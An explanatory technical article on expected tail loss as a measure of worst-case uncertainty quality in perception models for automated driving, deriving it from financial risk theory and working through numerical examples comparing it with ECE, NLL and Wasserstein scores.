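# Expected tail loss as a measure of worst-case uncertainty quality in safety-critical perception

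## Uncertainty estimates in perception and how they are usually scored

Expected tail loss (ETL) measures how far a perception model's errors can exceed its stated uncertainty. A perception system is the part of a machine, such as a self-driving car or a drone, that uses camera images and other sensor data to estimate which objects are nearby, how large they are, and how far away. Many perception models attach an uncertainty estimate to each value, in the form of a standard deviation (σ) that gives the likely size of the error. These estimates are usually scored by averaging over a whole test set, whereas ETL, which comes from financial risk theory, averages only the worst cases, typically the worst 1%.

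Take an object detector that reports a car 46 metres ahead, with a σ of 0.5 metres. Other software then uses both numbers. A tracker, which follows each object from one moment to the next, often runs on a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts where the object should be by now and corrects the prediction with the new measurement. In one dimension, the share of the correction that the filter accepts is

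K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the tracker's prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. A noisy measurement has a large R and leaves the prediction mostly in place, as *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (2025) explains for the tracking of vehicles from the air.

Suppose the tracker had predicted 41 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and 41 metres is the truth. With σ at 0.5 metres, K is 0.8, so the tracker moves the car to 45 metres and lowers its own standard deviation to about 0.45. Had the detector reported the same wrong distance with a σ of 5 metres, K would have been about 0.04 and the car would have moved by 20 centimetres. The detector's error is 5 metres both times; only σ differs. (Many trackers would discard a measurement so far from the prediction, but when an object first appears there is no prediction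 to compare it with.)

Not every tracker uses the detector's σ. Most practical systems use one fixed R for all object classes, according to *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026). *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) describes a common choice for R, the detector's mean squared error on a training set, and proposes using a separate R for each detection instead. *Uncertainty-Aware AB3DMOT by Variational 3D Object Detection* (2023) reports better tracking from this change. In *UncertaintyTrack*, Lee and Waslander (2024) used informative uncertainty estimates to reduce the number of times a tracker confused one object with another by around 19%.

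Planners, which choose the vehicle's path, use σ more directly. Some compute the probability of collision from the uncertain positions of other vehicles and keep it low. *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning* (2025) studies this approach. The planner in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) enlarges each obstacle until the enlarged shape covers the true one with a prescribed probability. If errors are normally distributed, 99% confidence in a single direction requires a margin of 2.33σ. In the example, that margin is about 1.2 metres, which is too small because the car is 5 metres closer than reported.

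### Where σ comes from

Errors have two main sources. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data. For example, a laser scanner measures distant objects less precisely than near ones, and two people who draw a box around the same pedestrian draw slightly different boxes. Epistemic uncertainty is the model's lack of knowledge, for instance about a kind of vehicle that rarely appears in its training data. More training data reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*).

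A neural network can produce a σ in several ways, and three are common.

The first is a variance output. Alongside the estimate μ, the network outputs a variance σ². There are no training labels for σ², so the network learns it through the training objective, which contains the terms log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ², where y is the true value. For any given error, this sum is smallest when σ² equals the squared error, so the network learns to give large variances to the kinds of input on which it tends to err. This captures data noise but offers little protection in unfamiliar scenes, because the variance is itself learned from data, and Valdenegro-Toro warns against expecting it to carry over to inputs outside the training set.

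Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this after training, so the same image gives a slightly different answer each time, and the spread of the answers serves as σ. In its standard form, it reflects mainly epistemic uncertainty. *Wasserstein Dropout* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2020), which proposed expected tail loss (ETL) as a measure of worst-case uncertainty quality, ran its object detector 50 times on each test image.

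An ensemble is a set of networks, often five, that differ in their random starting weights. If each network i reports its own μᵢ and σᵢ, the combined variance is

σ² = mean of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The first term estimates the data noise, and the second measures how much the networks' predictions differ, which is the epistemic part. An ensemble takes several times the computation of a single network. Another weakness is that networks trained on the same images can predict the same wrong distance, which makes σ small despite the error.

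### The normalized residual

All of these methods deliver a pair (μ, σ), and the same question applies to each pair: how large was the error compared with the error that σ led one to expect? The normalized residual answers it:

r = (μ − y) / σ

For the car that the detector placed at 46 metres, r is (46 − 41)/0.5 = 10. If σ had been 5 metres, r would have been 1.

Most scores assume that the prediction describes a normal (Gaussian) distribution. If that description is right, y varies around μ with standard deviation σ, so μ − y is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Dividing by σ gives the residual r, which follows the standard normal distribution whatever μ and σ were. A tester can therefore pool residuals from near and far objects, in clear weather or fog. About 68.3% of residuals should lie between −1 and 1, and 99.7% between −3 and 3. A residual of 10 or more in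 either direction should occur only about once in 10²³ cases, so even one in a test set is too unlikely to be due to chance.

Engineers who work with Kalman filters have long used the square of this quantity as a check. For a single measured value, r² should average 1. Osterburg and colleagues applied the multi-value version to trackers on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and found severe overconfidence. For nine measured quantities, their most consistent tracker averaged 20.4, while correct uncertainties would have given at most 9.

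### Two common scores

A single residual says little about a model, since even a perfect σ goes with a large error now and then. Testers therefore look at calibration, the agreement between predicted uncertainties and the errors that occur, judged over a whole dataset. (Usage varies. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression*, count accurate predictions as part of calibration, and note that some authors use the word for the act of correcting a model.)

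The expected calibration error (ECE) compares frequencies. Let Φ(r) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below r. If the residuals are standard normal, the values Φ(r) spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sicking and colleagues divide that range into B equal bins and add up the gaps:

ECE = Σⱼ |pⱼ − 1/B|

Here pⱼ is the share of residuals whose Φ(r) falls into bin j. A perfect match gives 0, and no model can score 2 or more. (The same name covers a different formula for classifiers, which compares stated confidence with the share of correct answers.)

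ECE measures whether small, medium and large residuals occur in the proportions the model predicts, but not how accurate the model is. A detector that always reported the average distance, with the overall spread of distances as its σ, would be useless for driving, yet its ECE would be close to 0 if the distances were normally distributed.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) does take accuracy into account. It is low when the predicted distribution gave the true value a high probability:

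NLL = (1/N) Σᵢ [log σᵢ + (μᵢ − yᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)] + log √(2π)

The last term is a constant that Sicking and colleagues leave out. The fraction equals r²/2. A small σ lowers the first term but raises the second steeply if the error is large. Without the constant, the car at 46 metres contributes 49.3 when σ is 0.5 metres and 2.1 when σ is 5 metres. NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true distribution, so overstating or understating σ does not help on average.

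An NLL value is hard to interpret because it mixes accuracy with the quality of σ. In an example from Sicking and colleagues, the values 0, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and 0 get an NLL of about 0.9 against a standard normal prediction, while 0.5, −0.4, 0, −1.9 and −0.7 get about 1.4. The second set scores worse, although it looks far more like a sample from that distribution. For the first set, σ is much too large. Even two perfectly calibrated models differ in NLL if one has larger errors. If its errors are twice as large, its NLL is higher by log 2, or about 0.7. So no fixed NLL value counts as good.

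The two kinds of score can also contradict each other. Wibbeke and colleagues trained ensembles on 16 real-world datasets and ranked the results by each of more than a dozen measures. NLL and a close relative of ECE fell into different groups, and the rankings broadly agreed within each group but were partly reversed between the two. They also took perfectly calibrated predictions and shrank every σ by 10%. The measures based on bins and thresholds mostly changed by at least the 3% that the study required, but NLL and its relatives mostly did not.

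### What the averages leave out

ECE weights each bin's calibration error by the bin's share of the dataset, and NLL is a mean over the whole dataset, so a few severe failures can have little effect on either score.

Two hypothetical detectors are tested on 10,000 objects. Detector A reports a σ of 0.5 metres for every object, which is exactly right for 9,990 of them. For the other ten, the error is 5 metres, so r is 10. Detector B reports a σ of 0.55 metres for every object and is always right. B is slightly less precise than A but has no gross failures, so most people would prefer it in their car.

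With ten bins, the ten failures raise A's expected ECE by less than 0.002. This is too small to notice, since chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.024 on a test set of this size. The size of the failures hardly matters either. The highest of the ten bins begins at r = 1.28, so a residual of 1.3 counts the same as one of 10 or 1,000. More bins would move that boundary outwards but not remove it. Valdenegro-Toro recommends considering the worst bin instead of the sum for risk-averse applications, but this does not help because the bin with the ten failures also holds about a thousand ordinary residuals.

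NLL has no upper limit, and each failure adds about 50 to A's total. Averaged over 10,000 objects, the ten failures together add only 0.05. A's mean NLL is −0.144 and B's is −0.098 (again without the constant). Lower is better, so A ranks ahead of B, because its small advantage on thousands of ordinary objects outweighs the ten cases in which its reported σ was wrong by a factor of ten.

Extreme enough failures do show up in NLL. A σ close to zero can push the average into the millions, as happened to one type of network in the experiments of Sicking and colleagues. But the average then no longer reflects the other predictions, and a tester who sees only that number cannot tell whether one prediction was extremely wrong or many were moderately wrong.

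### The proposal to score the worst 1%

Sicking and Akila, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, did this research within KI Absicherung, a publicly funded German project on safe AI for automated driving. Their 2020 paper mainly presents a training method that adjusts dropout so that the spread of a network's outputs matches the noise in the data. To evaluate the result, they proposed two scores meant to remain sensitive when σ is badly wrong. The first measures the distance between the observed residuals and a standard normal distribution, and does not level off as ECE does. The second is ETL, the average of the absolute residuals |r| beyond their 99% quantile on the test set. In the example above, the worst 1% is 100 objects, so the ten failures make up a tenth of the scored objects instead of a thousandth.

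Their reasons had to do with safety. Critical situations are rare, and so scarce in datasets, and a σ that is much too small can do more harm there than one that is much too large, which would probably just make the vehicle cautious. They also hoped that understanding these cases better might help to set lower bounds on how well a safety-critical system operates. They considered ETL worth studying once the overall distribution of uncertainty estimates is acceptable, by ECE for example, and did not present it as a replacement for the other scores. On the standard datasets, they computed it only for the three methods with the best ECE. Two years later, *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022), written with researchers from Volkswagen, listed ETL next to NLL and ECE as the measure for worst cases of uncertainty quality.

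## Expected tail loss in risk theory

In finance, where ETL originated, a portfolio that does well on average can still ruin its owner on a few bad days. Let X be the loss on a portfolio over some period, with gains as negative losses, and let α be the tail level, for example 0.99. The value at risk (VaR) is the α-quantile of X:

VaR = the smallest c for which P(X ≤ c) ≥ α

If X has a continuous distribution, losses exceed VaR with probability exactly 1 − α, and ETL is the mean of those larger losses:

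ETL = E[X | X > VaR]

For a normally distributed loss with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of €1 million, VaR at 0.99 is €2.33 million and ETL is €2.67 million.

Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori point out in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* that VaR, often described as the most a portfolio can lose outside its worst cases, is also the least it can lose in those cases. They compare two portfolios worth €1,000 each. One loses exactly €100 in each of its worst 5% of cases. The other includes bets with no upper limit on the loss, in a proportion that makes its VaR at 0.95 also €100. Only ETL distinguishes them. VaR can also miss a danger completely. A firm that insures others against an event with a probability below 5% has a negative VaR at 0.95, because in more than 95% of cases it only collects the premium.

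ETL has several names. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, use conditional value at risk (CVaR), while Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, prefer expected shortfall, the term that bank regulators adopted. Some authors state the level as the size of the tail, so their CVaR at 0.01 is ETL at 0.99.

### Losses with jumps

The definition above needs a correction when any single value of X has positive probability, because the distribution function then jumps at that value. The empirical distribution of a finite sample, such as the residuals from a test set, always has such jumps.

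In an example adapted from Acerbi and colleagues, a bond costs 98.9 and pays back 100 with a probability of 95%, 90 with 2% and 70 with 3%. The loss is −1.1 (a gain), 8.9 or 28.9. At a tail level of 0.96, VaR is 8.9. ETL should be the mean loss in the worst 4% of cases, but neither the losses above VaR nor those at or above it make up exactly 4%. Losses above 8.9 make up 3% of cases, with a mean of 28.9, and losses of 8.9 or more make up 5%, with a mean of 20.9.

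Rockafellar and Uryasev solve this by splitting the probability at the jump. The worst 4% then consists of the 3% with a loss of 28.9 and half of the 2% with a loss of 8.9:

ETL = (0.03 × 28.9 + 0.01 × 8.9) / 0.04 = 23.9

In general, ETL is a weighted average of VaR and the mean loss beyond it:

ETL = λ · VaR + (1 − λ) · E[X | X > VaR], with λ = (P(X ≤ VaR) − α) / (1 − α)

For the bond, λ is 0.25. For a continuous distribution it is 0, which leaves the plain conditional mean. (If no loss can exceed VaR, ETL equals VaR.)

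The split also makes ETL less sensitive to the exact level chosen. The bond's VaR jumps from 8.9 to 28.9 as α passes 0.97, whereas its ETL approaches 28.9 gradually.

### The minimization formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev also showed that ETL is the minimum of a simple function:

ETL = min over c of F(c), where F(c) = c + E[max(X − c, 0)] / (1 − α)

One way to read F is to think of c as a reserve that a bank sets aside. Each euro of reserve costs one euro, and each euro of loss beyond the reserve costs 1/(1 − α) euros, which is 100 euros at a level of 0.99. Raising the reserve by a euro saves that penalty whenever the loss exceeds c. The slope of F is therefore

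dF/dc = 1 − P(X > c) / (1 − α)

As long as the probability of a loss above c is greater than 1 − α, the slope of F is negative and a larger reserve lowers F. The slope turns positive once that probability drops below 1 − α, so the minimum lies where the probability is exactly 1 − α. That value of c is the quantile, VaR. The second term of F is then the average amount by which the worst losses exceed VaR. Adding VaR gives the mean of the worst losses, which is ETL.

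With jumps, the slope may switch from negative to positive without ever being zero, but the minimum is still at VaR and its value already includes the split. For the bond at 0.96, F is 26.4 at c = −1.1, 23.9 at c = 8.9 and 28.9 at c = 28.9. (If F is flat at the bottom, VaR is the lowest minimizing c.)

The formula made ETL practical because an investor can search for the best portfolio and the best c at the same time, without computing a quantile for each candidate portfolio. If the loss is a weighted sum of the losses on individual assets and the distribution consists of finitely many scenarios, the search becomes a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently even when it is large.

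### Coherence

In the late 1990s, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four axioms for a sensible measure of risk, ρ. They called a measure that satisfies all four coherent. For losses X and Y, the axioms are:

- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + a) = ρ(X) + a, so a certain extra loss of a raises the risk by a.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(hX) = hρ(X) for any h > 0, so doubling a position doubles its risk.
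- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so combining two positions never creates additional risk.

VaR satisfies the first three but not subadditivity. To show this, Acerbi and colleagues use two bonds like the one above, from competing companies of which at most one can default. An investor who holds both loses 27.8 with a probability of 6%, loses 7.8 with 4%, and gains 2.2 with 90%. At a level of 0.96, the results are:

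| | Bond A | Bond B | Sum of the separate values | Both bonds in one portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 27.8 |
| ETL | 23.9 | 23.9 | 47.8 | 27.8 |

For a single bond, the severe default has a probability of 3%. It lies beyond the quantile, so VaR does not register it. Together, the two severe defaults have a probability of 6%, and VaR jumps to the large loss. An investor who minimized VaR would put all the money into one bond, although holding both halves the largest possible loss per euro, roughly speaking. (Acerbi and colleagues set the level at 0.95, where the quantile of a single bond is not unique. They take its upper end and get the same values for VaR, with an ETL of 20.9 per bond.)

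ETL cannot fail in this way, as a sample shows. In the combined portfolio's worst 1% of cases, bond A's total losses cannot exceed its total losses in its own worst 1%, and the same holds for B. The proof requires tails of equal size, so the plain conditional mean can violate subadditivity when the loss distribution has jumps.

Acerbi and Tasche illustrate why subadditivity matters in practice with a bank that has several branches. If each branch holds enough capital for its own risk, a regulator would like to conclude that the whole bank does too, but this does not follow when risk is measured by VaR. Acerbi and Tasche deny that VaR is a measure of risk at all, and compare using it to taking the temperature with a barometer. The dispute has little practical effect when losses are normally distributed, because VaR is then subadditive, but it matters when losses are heavy-tailed or come in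 jumps.

### The change in bank regulation

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold. Its earlier rules based the capital for trading losses on VaR at 99%, and that capital proved too small in the financial crisis. In its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), the Committee objected that VaR does not capture the size of losses in the tail, and that the old rules had given banks an incentive to take on tail risks. The insurance seller above illustrates this incentive, because the rare payout does not raise VaR and so requires no capital.

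The Committee replaced VaR at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5%. The lower percentage does not weaken the requirement, because expected shortfall averages all losses beyond its quantile. For a normal distribution, VaR at 99% is 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34. For a heavy-tailed distribution, the new measure is higher than the old one. For example, under Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, VaR is 4.54 and expected shortfall is 5.04. The Committee also expected the new measure to give more stable results and often to be less sensitive to extreme outliers. In a year of 250 trading days, the worst 2.5% is about six days, while the worst 1% is two or three.

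The final standards came out in January 2016, according to *Revised market risk framework* (2017), a summary by the Bank for International Settlements. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the chapter that now contains the rule, banks must also calibrate the measure to the 12-month period of stress in which their current portfolio would have lost most, chosen from a history going back to at least 2007. The chapter also limits the credit for diversification by basing half of the capital requirement on the expected shortfall of the whole bank and half on the sum of separate values for interest rates, shares and other classes of risk. In 2013 the Committee had warned that assumed diversification benefits can disappear under stress.

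VaR has not vanished from the rules. Banks still use it for the risk that a borrower defaults, at 99.9% over one year, a level at which the chapter rules out robust direct validation by comparing forecasts with later losses. (VaR also has the advantage of being elicitable, a property that makes competing forecasts easy to score and that ETL lacks on its own.)

So far, little can be concluded about how well expected shortfall works in practice. Banks may use a standardised calculation instead of their own models, and *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, both did so. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that temporary relief has done little to encourage the use of internal models in Europe. US regulators proposed their version of the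 rules without a deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*).

### The case for axioms in robotics

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, wanted robotics to follow finance in how it assesses risk. Robot designers mostly summarized uncertain costs by their average or by the worst case. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that passengers would be content with a car that does not crash on average, but a car that had to rule out every crash could not drive at all. ETL lies between the average and the worst case, and the tail level determines how close it is to either.

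To decide which measures are sensible, Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to cover the costs it could cause, such as repairs after an accident. The deposit is the robot's risk, ρ. Each of the four axioms is then a rule for how the agency sets deposits. For example, if one car causes higher costs than another in both sun and rain, its deposit must not be smaller. Majumdar and Pavone add two more axioms. If two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both must equal the sum of their separate deposits, and robots with the same distribution of costs must require the same deposit. ETL, the average and the worst case all satisfy the six axioms. By a theorem from finance, every measure that satisfies them is a weighted average of ETLs at different levels.

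Their main warning concerns a popular rule that adds the variance of the cost to its mean. Suppose that a robot can use one of two controllers and that four disturbances are equally likely:

| | Cost under disturbances 1, 2, 3, 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean + variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller π | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Controller π′ | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.75 | 0.6875 | 3.4375 |

Controller π′ is never better than π and is worse under disturbance 1. The rule violates monotonicity by selecting π′ anyway, because the low cost of π under disturbance 1 increases the variance of π.

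VaR leads to a more dangerous choice in another of their examples. The first option costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The second has the same probabilities, but its middle cost is 1.99 instead of 2 and its highest is 10 billion instead of 3. At a level of 0.7, the second option has the lower VaR, 1.99 compared with 2, but its ETL is about 6.7 billion, compared with 2.67 for the first.

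Majumdar and Pavone are less sure about subadditivity than about monotonicity. A humanoid robot may have to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, with a penalty for failing at each. It cannot do one without the other, so it is unclear what the sum of two separate risks would mean. They ask whether such low-level tasks need different axioms. They also note that ETL can be inconsistent over time, so that a plan may look unacceptable today even though it will look acceptable tomorrow whatever happens in between. This problem does not arise when a tester computes a score once, on a finished test set.

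*Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) surveys how other roboticists have since used tail measures for planning, control and verification. They apply ETL to costs, such as how close a robot comes to an obstacle. Sicking and colleagues apply it to normalized residuals, which changes what the axioms can justify.

### From losses to residuals

A normalized residual is a ratio, not a cost, so nothing here corresponds to the deposit in Majumdar and Pavone's argument. An error of 5 metres with a σ of 0.5 metres and an error of 5 centimetres with a σ of 5 millimetres both give |r| = 10, although only the larger error is likely to cause a crash.

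Monotonicity still holds in a formal sense, because a detector with a smaller |r| than another on every object also has a smaller ETL. But if a detector's errors are twice as large as another's on every object and its reported σ is three times as large, its residuals and its ETL are a third lower. Like controller π′, it is never better than the other when judged by the size of its errors. This is acceptable in a measure of uncertainty quality, but it means that ETL cannot measure the detector's overall risk. Positive homogeneity is more useful because it implies that ETL doubles if every σ is half as large as it should be.

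Subadditivity has little use in perception because nobody adds the residual for a pedestrian to the residual for a truck, whereas investors do add up the losses on their assets. A narrow exception arises when two detectors report the same σ and the vehicle averages their estimates while keeping that σ. The new residual is then the average of the two old ones, so coherence guarantees that the ETL of the combination is no higher than the average of the separate ETLs.

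Testers usually pool residuals from different conditions in one dataset, and subadditivity does not apply to this pooling. The pooled ETL can be higher than the ETL of either condition alone. Suppose a detector has 10,000 daytime residuals, of which 50 have |r| = 15, and 10,000 night-time residuals, of which 200 have |r| = 10. All others have |r| = 1. ETL at 0.99 is 8 by day and 10 by night. The worst 1% of the pooled set contains the 50 residuals of 15 and 150 of the residuals of 10, so the pooled ETL is 11.25. A good score in each condition therefore does not guarantee an equally good score overall.

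ETL's sensitivity to the depth of the tail does carry over, since it depends only on averaging beyond a quantile. Detector A from the earlier example had ten failures with |r| = 10 among 10,000 objects, and its other residuals were standard normal. The 99% quantile of its |r| is about 2.6. If the ten failures had |r| = 1,000, the quantile would stay the same, but ETL would rise from about 3.6 to about 103. For a planner that surrounds each object with a safety margin of a fixed number of σ, a margin equal to the quantile covers 99% of errors, and ETL is the average size of the remaining errors in σ.

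Coherence is also useful when losses are not added, because every coherent measure equals the highest average loss over some set of probability distributions. For ETL at 0.99, the set contains every reweighting of the data in which no case becomes more than 100 times as frequent. So if a vehicle moves to a region where the difficult cases in the test set are up to 100 times as common, its average |r| will not exceed the ETL from the test, provided the region presents no new kinds of cases and σ is as reliable for each kind as in the test.

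## Computing the measure from normalized residuals

Sicking and colleagues compute ETL in four steps:

1. For every prediction in the test set, collect the estimate μ, the reported σ and the true value y.
2. Compute the absolute normalized residual, |r| = |μ − y| / σ.
3. Find the 99% quantile of these values.
4. Average all the values above that quantile.

With 1,000 predictions, the result is the mean of the ten largest values of |r|.

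The absolute value puts errors in both directions into the same tail. If the direction matters, as it may when a car is closer than the detector reported, a tester can compute ETL separately for positive and negative residuals.

Only underestimated uncertainty enters the tail, because a σ that is too large makes |r| small. Suppose a model is perfect except that its σ is a hundred times too large for one object in ten. Its ETL is 2.86, slightly lower than the 2.89 of a perfect model, so detecting this kind of failure requires other scores.

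### Matching and rounding

A detection has a true value only if the tester can match it to a labelled object. Testers usually match them by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Sicking and colleagues excluded detections with an IoU of 0.1 or less, whereas Küppers, Schneider and Haselhoff (2022) used a threshold of 0.5 in *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection*.

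The IoU threshold for matching limits how large a residual can be. If a predicted box is 100 pixels wide and is the right size but too far to the left, its IoU falls to 0.5 at an error of 33 pixels and to 0.1 at 82 pixels. With a σ of 5 pixels, a threshold of 0.1 allows |r| to reach 16, and a threshold of 0.5 only 6.7. Anything worse counts as a missed object plus a false detection, neither of which affects ETL. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma et al., 2026) also scores only matched detections, because a failed detection has no meaningful residual. Two ETL values are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same matching rule.

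The worst 1% may not be a whole number of residuals; with 250 predictions, it is 2.5. Suppose the three largest values of |r| are 4.0, 3.0 and 2.6. The robot planner in *RCSP* (2026) uses the same kind of tail average and rounds the number of cases up, which here gives the mean of all three, 3.2. Rockafellar and Uryasev's definition counts the third value at half weight, which gives 3.32. The difference disappears in large test sets but matters in small ones. The smallest of the standard datasets that Sicking and colleagues used has 308 entries, which they divided into ten parts for testing. Each test then had about 31 residuals, and only the largest lay above the quantile, so the "mean of the worst 1%" was just that residual.

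### The value for a perfect model

A perfect model with normal errors has standard normal residuals, with the density φ(x) = e^(−x²/2) / √(2π). The 99% quantile of |r| is then 2.576, with 0.5% of residuals above 2.576 and 0.5% below −2.576. Both sides contribute equally to the mean:

ETL = 2 · ∫ x φ(x) dx / 0.01, integrated from 2.576 to infinity

The derivative of φ(x) is −x φ(x), so the integral is simply φ(2.576), which is 0.01446. This gives the reference value:

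ETL = 2 φ(2.576) / 0.01 = 2.89

For the portfolio with normally distributed losses, ETL at the same level was 2.67 standard deviations. The value is higher here because the worst 1% of |r| includes the outermost 0.5% from each tail of r, whereas the portfolio's worst 1% comes only from the loss tail.

Heavy-tailed residuals give a higher value even if their variance is exactly 1. Take Student's t distribution with ν = 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to unit variance. For each side, the formula that *Tail risk forecasting using Bayesian realized EGARCH models* (2020) uses for financial losses is

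ETL = g(t) / 0.005 · (ν + t²) / (ν − 1) · √((ν − 2) / ν)

where g is the density of the t distribution before rescaling and t is its 99.5% quantile, 5.84. The result is about 5.15.

### What a value above 2.89 can mean

A normal distribution also gives 5.15 if every σ is too small by a factor of 1.78. ETL alone cannot distinguish this from heavy tails, but the quantile from step 3 can help:

| Residuals | Mean of r² | 99% quantile of \|r\| | ETL | ETL / quantile |
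|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 1 | 2.58 | 2.89 | 1.12 |
| Normal, every σ too small by a factor of 1.78 | 3.17 | 4.58 | 5.15 | 1.12 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom, unit variance | 1 | 3.37 | 5.15 | 1.53 |

The ratio in the last column does not change when all the residuals grow by the same factor, so it depends only on the shape of the distribution. A tester who publishes the quantile next to ETL gives readers a rough way to tell the two cases apart. (A systematic error raises ETL too. If every estimate is too high by one σ and everything else is perfect, ETL is 3.67.)

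Normalized residuals can have heavy tails even when each error is normal. Suppose half of a detector's objects are near and half are distant, with normal errors whose standard deviations are 0.2 metres and 1 metre respectively. The detector reports 0.72 metres for every object, which is correct for the dataset as a whole. The pooled residuals are not normal, and ETL is 3.70, because almost the entire tail consists of distant objects. Student's t distribution extends this example to a continuous range of variances. As Klushyn and colleagues note, it is a mixture of normal distributions whose variances differ by a random factor. The residuals therefore look the same whether the noise is heavy-tailed or each error is normal and σ is wrong by a varying amount.

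Sampling alone can produce this effect. If a method computes σ as the sample standard deviation of five draws from the correct distribution, σ is sometimes far too small by chance. If we ignore noise in μ, the residuals then follow a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, and ETL is 6.3. With fifty draws, it is 3.0.

Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, examined the normalized residuals of models that predict the properties of materials. Student's t distribution fitted them well in 31 of 33 datasets. The degrees of freedom ranged from 1 to 1,743, so the residuals were practically normal in some datasets and extremely heavy-tailed in others, even though the σ values had already been corrected.

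Küppers and colleagues found something similar in object detectors. The errors of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, resembled a Cauchy distribution, which is Student's t with one degree of freedom. These errors had not been divided by σ, so part of the tail may come from mixing easy and difficult objects. But a Cauchy distribution also worked better than a normal one when they took each object's σ into account. For a second detector, RetinaNet, tested on everyday photographs, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.043 with a Cauchy distribution and 0.167 with a normal one. A Cauchy distribution has no finite mean, so its ETL is infinite. An ETL computed from a test set would still be finite, but it would tend to grow with the size of the set.

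Klushyn and colleagues suggest that training is partly responsible. The usual training objective for their type of keypoint network levels off for large errors, so training does little to correct gross mistakes. They also tried to correct the reported uncertainties by multiplying them by a constant factor for each type of keypoint. In the larger version of one network, this roughly halved the mismatch between predicted variances and squared errors, from 0.154 to 0.081, but the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of the predicted regions rose from 0.025 to 0.060. A constant factor can correct the spread of the residuals but not their shape, and the gap fell to 0.002 when they replaced the normal distribution with Student's t.

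If a model reports a Student t distribution, the reference value has to change. With three degrees of freedom and σ as the standard deviation, the correct value would be 5.15.

### One extreme residual among a thousand

The other score that Sicking and colleagues proposed alongside ETL is the 1-Wasserstein distance (WS). The tester sorts all the residuals, pairs each with the normal quantile of the same rank, and averages the distances:

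WS = (1/N) Σᵢ |r₍ᵢ₎ − zᵢ|

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest residual and zᵢ is approximately the normal quantile at (i − ½)/N. If a systematic error shifts otherwise perfect residuals by m, WS is |m|. If every σ is too small by a factor s, WS is 0.80 · (s − 1). If every σ is far too large, the residuals shrink towards zero and WS approaches 0.80. (Sicking and colleagues give this limit as 1, which is the value for the 2-Wasserstein distance, a version based on squared distances.)

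Suppose the ten largest values of |r| among 1,000 are 2.6, 2.6, 2.7, 2.7, 2.8, 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.6. They add up to 28.9, so ETL is 2.89 and the tail looks as it should. Then the error for one object grows while its σ stays the same, and its |r| rises from 3.6 to 23.6.

ETL rises to 4.89. ECE does not change, because both values fall into the same outermost bin. The mean NLL rises by (23.6² − 3.6²) / 2,000, or 0.27. This increase is noticeable, but a perfectly calibrated model would show the same one if all its errors were 31% larger, so the tester would have no particular reason to look for an outlier. WS rises by only about 0.02, because it averages over 1,000 residuals and only one has moved, by 20.

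The same ETL can result from one extreme residual or from smaller increases in several. It would also be 4.89 if each of the ten residuals had increased by 2. NLL would then rise by only 0.08, because it depends on the squared residuals and so reacts most strongly to a single extreme value. With only ten cases in the tail, the tester can inspect each one. The cause may be a wrong label or a recognizable failure, such as the confusion of left and right legs that Klushyn and colleagues found in their keypoint network.

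Sicking and colleagues acknowledge that WS is susceptible to outliers and suggest that a tester could filter out the most extreme ones. Doing this for ETL would defeat its purpose of measuring the extremes, unless an inspection shows that the label was wrong.

### Why lower is not always better

Multiplying every σ by a positive constant c divides every |r| by c and, because ETL is positively homogeneous, divides ETL by c too. A model can therefore make its ETL arbitrarily small by overstating σ. For example, a detector with normally distributed errors and a correct σ of 0.5 metres has an ETL of 2.89. If it reported 5 metres instead, its ETL would fall to 0.29, although its estimates would be no better and a planner that relied on σ would keep far too much distance. The target is 2.89, and a value well below it is a sign that σ is too large.

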